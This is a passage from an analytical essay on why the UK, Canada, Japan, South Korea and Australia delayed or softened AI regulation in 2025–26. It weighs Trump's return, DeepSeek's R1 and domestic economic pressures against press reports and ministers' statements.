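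Some evidence could still show that DeepSeek played a larger part. Drafts of the summit programme might show that the organisers dropped the safety panels after 27 January and discussed DeepSeek when they did so. Commission papers might show that officials raised the InvestAI target, or first proposed delaying part of the AI Act, because of R1. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K3, competed with the latest American ones and again made share prices fall. It came too late to have caused the AI omnibus, which the EU adopted that month. But if European governments now try to loosen the rules for general-purpose models and give Kimi K3 as their reason, it would be more plausible that R1 had a similar effect in 2025.

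## Trump's return and Britain's postponed AI bill, November 2024 to mid-2026

On 11 February 2025, the day von der Leyen launched InvestAI, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Britain joined the United States that day in refusing to sign the summit's closing statement. Thirteen days later, The Guardian reported that Labour had delayed its AI bill because of Trump. The British delay is a good test of whether Trump's return explains the allies' shift, because it closely followed American events. France had turned against binding rules a year before Trump won, and Draghi had published his report two months before the election.

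### How Washington could influence an ally

An American president can penalise an ally for a policy. In the week of the summit, Trump decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium imports, including those from Britain and the EU. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Britain was not going to retaliate immediately because it wanted to stay on good terms with the new administration. Later that month, Trump signed the order on technology tariffs that Kraus describes. British ministers had reason to worry about the order, even if it did not concern AI testing, because their bill was aimed mostly at American-owned firms.

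Fear of losing investment can influence ministers even if nobody threatens them. A company choosing where to build a data centre can avoid a country whose rules it dislikes, and each US rule that Trump scrapped would make a similar British rule look more unusual. Ministers also needed companies' cooperation for the AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models under voluntary agreements. A developer annoyed by a new law could in principle have stopped sharing its models before the law took effect.

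Trump's return also left Britain without an American partner in regulating AI. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets. A British law on frontier models would therefore achieve more if the US had a similar one, and a minister might lose interest in legislating alone even if no one in Washington had asked Britain to hold back.

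Each of these pressures should produce different evidence. A threat would probably come up in trade talks, while a fear about investment would probably show in ministers' dealings with companies. If ministers had lost a partner, they would probably talk about waiting for international agreement.

### What the new administration did

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (quoted in Rachovitsa, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*). In February the director of the American AI Safety Institute resigned, leaving the institute's future in doubt.

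In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He wanted the United States to remain other countries' preferred supplier of AI, and promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the US with American chips. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and never become a tool of censorship. He invited other governments to copy the American approach "if it makes sense for your nations".

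His examples of bad foreign rules were two EU laws, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. Neither is about testing frontier models. A British minister could have concluded from the speech that a narrow testing law was safe, or that any new duty on American companies would cause trouble. The speech came too late to explain why the bill had missed its first deadline.

### The bill's first eight months

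Labour had already weakened its June 2024 manifesto promise by the time of the King's Speech a month later. Jones (2026) calls the speech's wording "somewhat more tentative" in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, ministers planned a short bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp* (2025) reports that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed in November 2023 to let governments test their frontier models before release.

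Ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. On 6 November, the day after the American election, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that Britain would legislate within the next year. According to the newspaper's report, reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, he promised to present the bill in the current parliament, which could last until 2029. But Tech Monitor wrote that he meant the current session, which would normally end much sooner.

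On 21 November a minister also told the House of Lords that the government was committed to binding requirements and to giving the institute a basis in law, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). In early December Kyle assured MPs that the law would be no stricter than the voluntary code, Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law, tech minister says*.

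In February 2025 Patrick Vallance, the science minister, told MPs that "there is no bill at the moment". He probably said it on 11 February, the day of Vance's speech, when he gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which oversees his department (*Work of the Science Minister*, 2025).

### What three anonymous sources can show

The claim that Britain delayed its AI bill because of Trump rests largely on The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (24 February 2025). Three Labour sources who knew about the plans told the newspaper not to expect the bill in Parliament before the summer. A senior one said it was "properly in the background", with no firm proposals for what it would contain. Another said that officials had prepared a version months earlier, but that its future was now uncertain because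 of Trump, since ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The newspaper itself said that Trump's election had led to a rethink.

The Guardian's report comes closer than anything else on the public record about Britain to supplying this kind of testimony, which Kraus's essay lacked. It is good evidence of the delay, which all three sources described and later events confirmed, but much weaker evidence of its cause. Only one of the quoted remarks attributes the delay to Trump, and the person who made it, described as "briefed on the legislation", may have been present when ministers made the decision or may have heard about it from a colleague.

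Readers also cannot judge the source's motives. A supporter of the bill might have wanted to make ministers look weak, while a loyal adviser might have blamed Trump rather than admit that the work was behind schedule. The two quoted accounts also seem to conflict, because one describes a prepared draft and the other no firm proposals, but both could be accurate if ministers had never agreed to the draft.

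Later reports add little evidence of American influence. In March Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee, said its members had asked Vallance whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk explained the missing bill. She suspected American influence but did not say that anyone in government had confirmed it. In June The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025) repeated that ministers had waited to align with Trump, but cited no new source for this.

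Publicly, the government said it was still committed to legislation. A spokesperson told The Guardian in February that ministers were refining their proposals and would hold a consultation, so that the law could keep up with a fast-changing technology. That aim does not explain what had changed since December, when Kyle seemed to suggest the bill was at an advanced stage. The government had still not launched the consultation by 21 July, when the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked in the Lords when to expect it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

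Three days later a junior minister, Twycross (2025), gave a more revealing answer in a letter to another peer. She wrote that the government still intended to legislate but that any law "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". One would expect this position from a government that had lost its partner. Because Washington opposed new rules, waiting for a global approach could delay a British law for years.

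### The Paris statement and the institute's new name

Downing Street firmly denied that American influence was behind Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson said. The government agreed with much of the text, but objected that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. The Law Gazette accepted the government's explanation and concluded that Britain and America had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain seemed to find the statement too weak.

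Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government could disagree with. The Americans had reportedly questioned its wording, which was said to include references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Downing Street denied any connection to Britain's refusal, according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025). The head of UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

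The security objection was consistent with British complaints that the summit had little to do with frontier models. But summit statements are not binding, and a government that finds one too weak can sign it and say it wanted more. Refusing to sign put Britain alongside the United States in a week when the British government hoped to limit the damage from steel tariffs. Five months later Twycross gave the same reasons in almost the same words, which shows that the government had agreed on an explanation, but not whether the explanation was true.

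On 14 February, three days after the refusal, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name matched the work most people would expect of such an institute, namely research on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. The institute would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying it had concentrated on security from the start. The release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services.

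Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, sees the refusal to sign and the new name as parts of a single turn towards American priorities. The best evidence for this is that within three days of Vance demanding AI without ideological bias or censorship, Kyle promised that the institute would not look at bias or freedom of speech. If Hogarth was right about the institute's focus, Kyle was giving up little, and his promise looks like a gesture meant for Washington. Rachovitsa also found that "societal resilience" had replaced "societal impacts" in the institute's public materials.

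Other details fit the American explanation less well. Britain renamed its institute in February, about four months before the United States renamed its own. In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would continue to work on bias, and that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them. The British institute also helped lead two rounds of joint testing with its foreign counterparts, and Rachovitsa notes that the American institute took part in neither. Kyle seems to have changed the language more than the work, although he was careful to tell his Munich audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

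### Critch and Luke's domestic explanation

Critch and Luke, of the Productivity Institute in Manchester, argue in *The UK in the AI regulation debate* that blaming Trump is an "undeniably convenient" explanation for British policy. They describe British governments as alternating between maximising growth from AI and limiting its risks. Theresa May's 2017 industrial strategy treated AI as a source of growth. Boris Johnson and Rishi Sunak paid more attention to the dangers, and this attention peaked with the Bletchley summit. Keir Starmer then returned to May's approach.

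Critch and Luke find signs of this return throughout Labour's time in office, beginning with the action plan that Kyle commissioned from Clifford. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced a wave of deregulation, and ministers told regulators to do more for growth. The government also forced out the chair of the competition authority and replaced him with Doug Gurr, who had close ties to the technology sector. Critch and Luke argue that the government had its own reasons for light regulation and was not driven "solely" by American influence.

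Much of their evidence dates from after Trump's victory, which makes it weaker evidence that the causes came earlier. The action plan appeared a week before the inauguration, and Reeves's deregulation and the change at the competition authority also came after the election. Their strongest evidence is Kyle's commission to Clifford, because it dates from July 2024. They could have added that month's King's Speech, in which ministers softened a manifesto promise weeks after winning power with a large majority.

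The bill is harder for Critch and Luke to explain. Labour wanted growth when it promised the bill in June 2024 and when it was still promising it that December, so the desire for growth alone cannot explain why ministers stopped promising early legislation between December and February. Pressure for growth did increase as forecasts worsened, as Critch and Luke say, but the bill would have had almost no effect on those forecasts. Kyle had told MPs that it would only require developers to do what they had already agreed to do.

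The dates do not fit a simple American explanation either. Ministers promised the bill again the day after Trump's election, two weeks later and a month later, so his victory probably did not persuade them straight away that the bill was impossible. They may have needed time to see what he would do. But the government could have missed its Christmas deadline without any American influence, because it had not begun the public consultation it was planning, and new governments often set deadlines that their officials cannot meet.

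Between the last firm promise and Vallance's admission, Britain published the action plan, Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, and DeepSeek released R1. The public record is not enough to fully separate the effects of these events on the bill. The two explanations overlap. Critch and Luke think Labour feared that AI companies would invest less in a country with stricter rules, and The Guardian's source described the same fear. The explanations differ on how much Trump affected that fear.

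Trump's return probably made the bill much harder for ministers to pursue. While Biden's order was in force, American developers faced safety requirements at home, so a British law making their own promises legally binding would not have stood out. After January 2025, Britain would have been making testing compulsory just as the United States was abandoning its own rules. Complying would have cost companies no more than before, but they and the White House would have seen the law as much more significant. Labour's desire for growth therefore explains why ministers were willing to postpone the bill, but Trump's return better explains why they did so that winter.

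Ministers postponed the AI bill despite public support for regulation. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 88 per cent of the British public thought the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. More than three-quarters wanted the government or regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

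### Copyright and a change of minister

The delays after February also had other causes. On 29 April Vallance told MPs that the law would focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. Hersey (2025), in *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist, minister signals*, took this to mean that ministers would hold the bill back for more advanced systems than they had first intended to cover. Vallance had told the committee in February that some people expected artificial general intelligence within a year or two and others not for a decade or more, so a law aimed at such systems had no obvious deadline.

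In June The Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would cover copyright as well as safety, and it would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which several sources expected in May 2026. The government was fighting the House of Lords over a separate data bill. Ministers wanted to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Paul McCartney, Elton John and Kate Bush campaigned against this, and peers voted to make the companies disclose what they had used. A government source told the newspaper that the AI bill could be the "vehicle" for resolving the copyright dispute.

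The copyright dispute is a good explanation for how a short bill became a long one, but it does not explain the first delay, because the government was then treating safety and copyright as separate matters. The dispute also did not force ministers to combine the two, since they could have introduced the short testing bill first. They may have been afraid to do so because peers had just used a bill about data to attack the government's copyright policy, and could have done the same with any bill about AI.

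Combining copyright and AI testing in one bill tied the testing rules to a dispute that ministers could not settle. On 18 March 2026 the government published the report on copyright and AI that the data law required, according to UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). The Law Gazette reported that the government had received 11,520 responses to its consultation, many based on template letters. It then abandoned the opt-out plan and said it would not change copyright law until it was confident reform would work, the Gazette reported. Two months before the King's Speech, ministers therefore had no copyright reform to put in the comprehensive bill.

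By then Kyle had left the department. In September 2025 Starmer made him business secretary and gave the technology job to Liz Kendall, previously the work and pensions secretary. In March 2026 she told a Lords committee that using science and technology to grow the economy was her "absolute first priority", and said that five new AI growth zones were creating 15,000 jobs. She then mentioned poorer regions, children's safety online and better public services, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Her opening list did not include the AI bill.

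A new minister often cares less about a predecessor's unfinished bill, so the change of minister may have helped keep the AI bill out of the 2026 programme. But it came too late to explain the delays of February and June 2025, and Vallance stayed on as science minister, so the department kept someone who knew the plans well.

### The trade and technology deals

Britain did not promise to drop the bill in either of the two deals it announced with the United States in 2025. The Economic Prosperity Deal of 8 May was mostly about tariffs on goods such as cars and steel. It left digital trade for later negotiation and was not legally binding. The Technology Prosperity Deal of 18 September was a memorandum of understanding and was also not legally binding. The two governments said in it that they intended to work together on "pro-innovation" AI policy and to continue the partnership between their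 testing institutes.

The September wording implies a shared preference for light rules. Ministers could still have presented a law on testing as compatible with it, particularly as the two institutes were supposed to keep studying the most advanced models together. Ministers could also have given private assurances about the bill that would not appear in the published texts.

Both deals came after the February delay, so they cannot have caused it, although the negotiations may have helped prolong it. A government asking for lower tariffs has good reason not to publish a bill aimed at American companies. But when Washington suspended the technology deal in December 2025, its reported complaints were about Britain's digital services tax and food standards, not AI testing.

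### The King's Speech of 2026

On 13 May 2026 the government announced its plans for the new parliamentary session. The briefing notes in *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) list 37 bills and draft bills, but no AI bill.

The measure that dealt most with AI was a Regulating for Growth Bill, intended to loosen rules. It would give leading regulators, such as the Environment Agency, a stronger duty to consider growth. The bill would also create "sandboxes", controlled trials in which the government could relax or suspend laws so that companies could test new products, including AI systems, on real customers. If a trial went well, the government could quickly make the change permanent. Ministers insisted that the bill was "not about deregulation" and promised safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. To justify it, they cited a finding that nearly a third of the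 leaders of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. They did not say how many were worried about each.

The sandbox plan fits Critch and Luke's account well because it continues a domestic policy of using regulation to attract business and can be explained without American pressure. But the plan does not explain why the other bill was missing. A government could relax the rules for companies using AI in hospitals or on ships and still require a handful of developers to submit their most powerful models for testing. Labour had planned a similar combination in 2024.

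Kyle opened the Commons debate on the economic part of the programme five days later (Parallel Parliament, *Backing Business to Create Economic Growth*, 2026). In the Lords on 4 June, peers were still asking for an AI bill, and one proposed that a committee of both Houses examine a draft (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government had also not carried out the second half of its original plan. Kyle had promised the day after Trump's election to make the AI Security Institute independent, but by mid-2026 it was part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

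## 2025: Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia compared

Britain's delay is hard to explain partly because so much happened in the same few weeks. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia faced the same American president and the same news about DeepSeek, but they entered 2025 with very different AI rules in place or planned. Canada had a bill before Parliament, Japan was planning a mild law, South Korea had just passed a binding one, and Australia had published a detailed proposal.

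At the end of 2025 the four countries still had very different AI laws. Australia's independent economic adviser, the Productivity Commission, surveyed AI laws in the 38 OECD countries in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). South Korea, like the EU, had a broad AI law. Japan had a narrow one, and Canada and Australia had none. Countries without an AI law produced almost half of the OECD's output, and those with a broad one about 35 per cent, so whichever approach a government chose, it could point to large economies that had done the same.

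### Canada loses a bill and decides not to bring it back

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have placed legal duties on companies that build or run "high-impact" AI systems. The government introduced it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. C-27 was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament until March. The suspension ended the parliamentary session, which caused all unfinished bills, including C-27, to lapse.

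The bill lapsed because Trudeau's position had collapsed, not because the government had decided that Canada needed lighter AI rules. Trump contributed indirectly, since the collapse followed the finance minister's resignation three weeks earlier in a dispute over how to prepare for his threatened tariffs. But the government had had two and a half years to pass the bill while Biden was president. DeepSeek released R1 two weeks after the bill lapsed, too late to have contributed.

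Mark Carney, who won Canada's April 2025 election, created an AI ministry in May and made the technology a pillar of his economic plan, according to the accountants' body CPA Ontario. The new minister, Evan Solomon, was also responsible for the federal agency that promotes economic development in southern Ontario. In his first speech, on 10 June, he said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", Global News reported in *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*.

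Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, still saw a role for regulation. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reports that he compared AI innovation to a bucking bronco that the government should not saddle but should stop from kicking people in the face. He also said that Bill C-27 was "not gone". Two weeks later he told Hemmadi (2025), a reporter for The Logic, that the government would not bring back the old AI law wholesale but was considering which parts to revive. In December, Australia's Productivity Commission could find no news of whether the Canadian government would revive any of them.

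Solomon's stated reason was economic, and he and his colleagues kept to it. A year later the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) opened with productivity and competitiveness. A senior official at the Bank of Canada had already called Canada's productivity problem an emergency in March 2024, when the government was still trying to pass the AI bill. By June 2025, American tariffs had also begun to threaten Canada's main export market, which made any source of growth more valuable.

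Tariffs could also have worked as a direct threat. On 29 June 2025 Canada scrapped its digital services tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. This shows that Washington could change Canadian technology policy and that Ottawa would admit it. But Solomon had announced his new approach almost three weeks earlier, and the AI bill had already lapsed, so Washington had no pending bill to oppose. American pressure is more likely to have discouraged Canada from writing a new one. Solomon told The Logic that Canada would not "regulate alone to stifle innovation", which resembles the British government's wish to wait for a global approach.

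Canada also had a domestic developer of language models to protect, Cohere. Shamir and Khullar note that Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere at the G7 summit Canada hosted that June. Canadian technology leaders responded to Solomon's speech by asking the government to buy from Canadian AI companies, according to BetaKit. They asked for contracts rather than lighter rules, and only after Solomon had announced the change. Their response suggests that Canadian companies liked the new approach, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

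### Did Japan shift at all?

Japan had never regulated AI strictly. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* points out that Japan's 2022 AI strategy made few references to governance compared with other countries' strategies. When Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, its main achievement on AI was the voluntary code of conduct from the Hiroshima process.

For a few months in 2024, Japan seemed ready to adopt stricter AI rules. Hiroki Habuka writes in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that a concept paper from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party recommended new rules for large foundation models in February, and that a white paper from the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team did the same in May.

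An expert committee under Japan's Cabinet Office then took a different view. In its interim report of 4 February 2025, it favoured relying on existing laws for each sector and on companies' voluntary measures. The committee rejected regulating only the largest models and argued that any future rules should depend on actual risk, not model size. It recommended a law to set up a central body that would plan policy and gather information about serious incidents, but without penalties for companies that failed to cooperate.

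Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law on 28 May 2025. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* notes that it contains no fines. The law's purpose clause describes AI as a fundamental technology for developing the economy and society (Government of Japan, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025).

Japan's government justified the AI Promotion Act by arguing that the country was falling behind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes the law as a direct response to low AI adoption and investment, and as carrying out a 2024 white paper's ambition to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country". Private investment in Japanese AI was $680 million in 2023, about a sixth of Britain's and a hundredth of America's, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

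This was a good reason to promote AI, but a less convincing reason to avoid regulating it. Japan had fallen that far behind under some of the lightest rules in the rich world, so strict AI laws cannot have been the cause. The government could answer that a country already short of investment should not risk discouraging more of it. Habuka makes the related point that start-ups often lack the staff to handle safety and governance.

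Habuka gives several other reasons for the change of mind, including the difficulty of assessing advanced models and Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order. The repeal probably came too late to explain it, since Trump revoked the order only a week before the market panic over DeepSeek on 27 January, and officials had released the draft report for public comment before that panic. They could have anticipated the repeal, which Trump had promised during his campaign, but then they would have needed no direct pressure from Washington.

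A domestic event is a better explanation. In October 2024, shortly before the American election, Japan's Liberal Democrats lost their majority, which made ambitious laws harder to pass. The minority government still passed this AI law seven months later, but the loss might have persuaded ministers to choose a version that few companies or opposition parties would fight.

Habuka writes that DeepSeek had little effect on the report because the committee had rejected special rules for large models before the company became famous. When members of parliament complained that DeepSeek's chatbot described the disputed Senkaku Islands as Chinese, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba promised to speed up the planned law. Japanese companies mostly welcomed DeepSeek's models and began to adapt them for their own products.

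The Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that Japan changed its position once other major countries began to see strict rules as a barrier to innovation. This is true of Japan's proposals but not of its laws. Japan never had strict AI laws to relax, and by the summer of 2025 it had slightly more AI law than before. The idea of binding rules for large models lasted about a year, and even then the government wanted to be known as friendly to AI. Japan's move is better described as a return to its usual policy after a brief experiment with ideas then popular in Washington and Brussels.

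### South Korea starts its law but defers the fines

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, the month after Trump's election, so his victory did not by itself stop an ally from legislating. But parliament also impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol that month for declaring martial law, so its members had probably not thought hard about how Washington would react.

South Korea's law was mild from the start. The maximum fine was 30 million won, or about $22,500, and Kraus quotes commentators who called the law "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's AI Act. According to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, it covers three areas: companies must meet safety duties for the most powerful models and other duties for "high-impact" uses, and they must label the output of generative AI.

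Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025 and promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, IAPP reports. On 8 September, his science ministry presented a draft decree to fill in the details of the AI Basic Act, guided by the principle of "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The government refused requests to suspend the law's regulatory provisions but offered a grace period on fines, Yoo (2025) reported the next day in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*. The ministry soon said the grace period would last at least a year.

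The privacy lawyer Min harshly criticizes the decree in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. The ministry could have added uses to the list of high-risk systems but chose not to. It applied the duties for powerful models only to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, so that few models would qualify. Companies that merely used a model would have few obligations if its developer had complied. The government also renamed its National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee. According to ministry documents Min quotes, the grace period would have an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

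The law nevertheless took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, and Korean officials described its duties for frontier models as the first of their kind in the world. Digital Today reported that inspectors would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. Companies still had legal duties, and those that cared about their reputation had a reason to meet them. The delay in fines probably changed companies' behaviour less than it might seem, because a $22,500 fine would hardly have deterred a large developer.

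Officials said the grace period would help companies adjust to a new law, and the timing supports that explanation. The ministry published its draft rules less than five months before the law took effect, so companies had little time to learn which systems it covered and what they had to label. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reported that start-ups were still warning about the burden when the law took effect. But lack of preparation does not explain the high compute threshold or the short list of risky uses. Those choices fit better with Lee's ambition to lead in AI, as does his suggestion, reported by IAPP, that the government relax some rules so that companies could train models on more data.

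Protecting domestic companies is plausibly part of that ambition. In August 2025, a month before the draft decree, the science ministry chose five Korean teams, including Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to build national AI models with public support. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt most Korean developers from the heaviest duties. However, it would also exempt many foreign models, and the ministry's choice of threshold does not prove that it meant to protect these companies.

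American trade pressure is harder to see in the decree. Seoul and Washington announced a tariff deal in July 2025, so Korean officials had strong reason to avoid offending Trump. Yet the ministry kept a requirement, falling mainly on large foreign companies, to appoint a representative in South Korea. It would apply to OpenAI and Google, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The thresholds include a million average daily users, according to the US International Trade Administration's export guide. In November, two months after the draft decree, South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules, with network fees and online platforms as the examples.

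DeepSeek could have influenced Korean policy, since R1 appeared after parliament had passed the law and more than seven months before the ministry drafted the decree. It could have made a place in the top three seem more urgent and more attainable. But Lee could justify that ambition without a Chinese model. A wish to catch up with DeepSeek would also explain the public money for Korean models better than it would explain a pause in small fines.

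### Australia's missing guardrails

Australia made the clearest change of the four. The Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), published that September, proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have to manage risks, test their systems, disclose information about their data and certify that they had complied. The government also suggested treating every general-purpose model above some technical threshold as high-risk, though it had not specified the threshold.

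Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, said in January 2025 that work on new AI rules was in "the final stages". On 2 December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead. The plan also set up an AI safety institute, with a budget of about A$30 million, to test models and advise regulators, but the institute would have no powers of its own.

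In between, Trump took office, Husic lost his job, and the government's economic advisers came out against the guardrails. Different people have since cited each of these events to explain the shift.

#### Trump and the former minister's account

Husic blames Trump for the change. "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump", he told ABC News (2026) in June. He said that Trump and Elon Musk were already angry about Australia's social media laws, and that the government decided to "duck that fight" over AI. His successor, Tim Ayres, told the same programme that the change had nothing to do with the Trump administration.

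Husic's account is better evidence than the anonymous remark about the British bill, because he gave his name and had run the policy himself. It also matches what Riley reported at the time in *Husic's AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump*, that the government had paused the guardrails because the US was heading in the opposite direction. Riley was writing while Husic was still minister, so the pause began before 13 May 2025.

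There are reasons for caution about this explanation. Husic left the ministry in a factional deal after the May election and has a motive to make his former colleagues look timid. Riley may have heard the explanation from Husic's own office, in which case their accounts have only one source. Husic was also out of the cabinet for the seven months before the plan appeared, so he has more authority on the pause than on the final decision.

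Ayres's best argument is that Australia had banned children under 16 from social media, a law that hit American companies much harder than risk assessments would have. The ban took effect in December 2025, the same month as the AI plan. This shows the government was not terrified of Trump, but ministers can take on one dispute and avoid a second, which is almost exactly what Husic says they did.

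On the day the plan was released, Sarah Ferguson asked Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, what had persuaded the government that it could manage without an AI act. He said the government had worked its "way through a process" and was watching how other governments responded (*Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*). When she pointed out that the government used to think differently, he named no new evidence. Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, complains that the proposal "evaporated" when Ayres replaced Husic, even though the government's own consultation had found existing laws inadequate.

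#### The Productivity Commission's advice

The change of minister mattered because the cabinet had disagreed. Husic had argued with the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, according to *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation*, a newspaper report from around August 2025. Chalmers was responsible for productivity, which had grown more slowly in the decade to 2020 than in any other decade in 60 years. On 13 December 2024, after Trump's election but before he took office, Chalmers had asked the Productivity Commission for ways to raise productivity.

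In its interim report of 5 August 2025, the commission estimated that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, and said that AI-specific rules should be a last resort. It wanted the guardrails put on hold until the government had checked where existing laws fell short (Dawson, 2025). Two weeks later, Startup Daily (2025) reported that ministers were moving to drop the idea of an AI act and that Labor members of parliament had split over it.

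The $116 billion is an estimate of what AI might add, not of what the guardrails would cost. The commission's more serious objections, in its final report, were to the design of the guardrails. They would apply to every high-risk use, even where a regulator already had similar rules, as the medicines regulator does for medical devices. They might also cover ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they would regulate companies' procedures, such as testing and record-keeping, without directly forbidding harm.

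The commission pointed to a 2024 law against sharing sexual images of people without their consent as a better model. It applies whether an image is real or a deepfake, so it will still work if the technology changes. This approach suits harms that people can identify in advance, but it is less suited to a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants. They may never learn what happened, and a duty to test the tool might be the only way to find out. Researchers at one Australian university centre told the commission that AI's complexity made existing laws extremely difficult to apply.

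The commission also argued, mostly from what companies had said, that uncertainty about the guardrails was discouraging them from adopting AI. The accounting software firm MYOB, for example, wanted to know when the guardrails would come and who would be liable under them. Passing the law could have settled those questions just as well as dropping it. The commission replied that new laws bring their own uncertainties until courts have interpreted them. It admitted that nobody knew how far regulation explained Australia's slow adoption of AI.

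The advice came too late to have caused the pause, but it probably helped to make it permanent, because Chalmers could now cite independent economists to support his side of the cabinet argument. However, he had commissioned the work himself, and its terms of reference asked for reforms to raise productivity, so the advisers were always likely to scrutinise new rules closely.

#### Companies, unions and trade

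Business groups wanted the government to finish checking existing laws before it imposed any mandatory rules. The commission lists Amazon, the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council and National Australia Bank among those who took this view. Unions, children's charities and AI safety groups mostly wanted a dedicated law. Many large companies, including Microsoft, Telstra and Atlassian, had said that large organisations already followed practices similar to the guardrails, which suggests the companies could have accepted them.

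The Australian government did the work in the order the companies had asked for, but it refused the exemption from copyright law that the Tech Council also wanted for training AI models. If lobbying alone explained Australian policy, the companies should have won on copyright too, since an exemption was worth more to AI developers than relief from the guardrails. Musicians and journalists may have been better organised on copyright than anyone was on AI safety.

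The safety chapter of the plan, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, offers some evidence of trade concerns. It mentions an agreement to develop a technology deal with the United States, much like Britain's, but does not connect the deal to the guardrails. Anthropic's agreement with the government and Microsoft's promise to invest A$25 billion both came in April 2026, after the plan, so they cannot explain why ministers adopted the new policy, though they may have given ministers a reason to keep it.

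#### The government changes direction again

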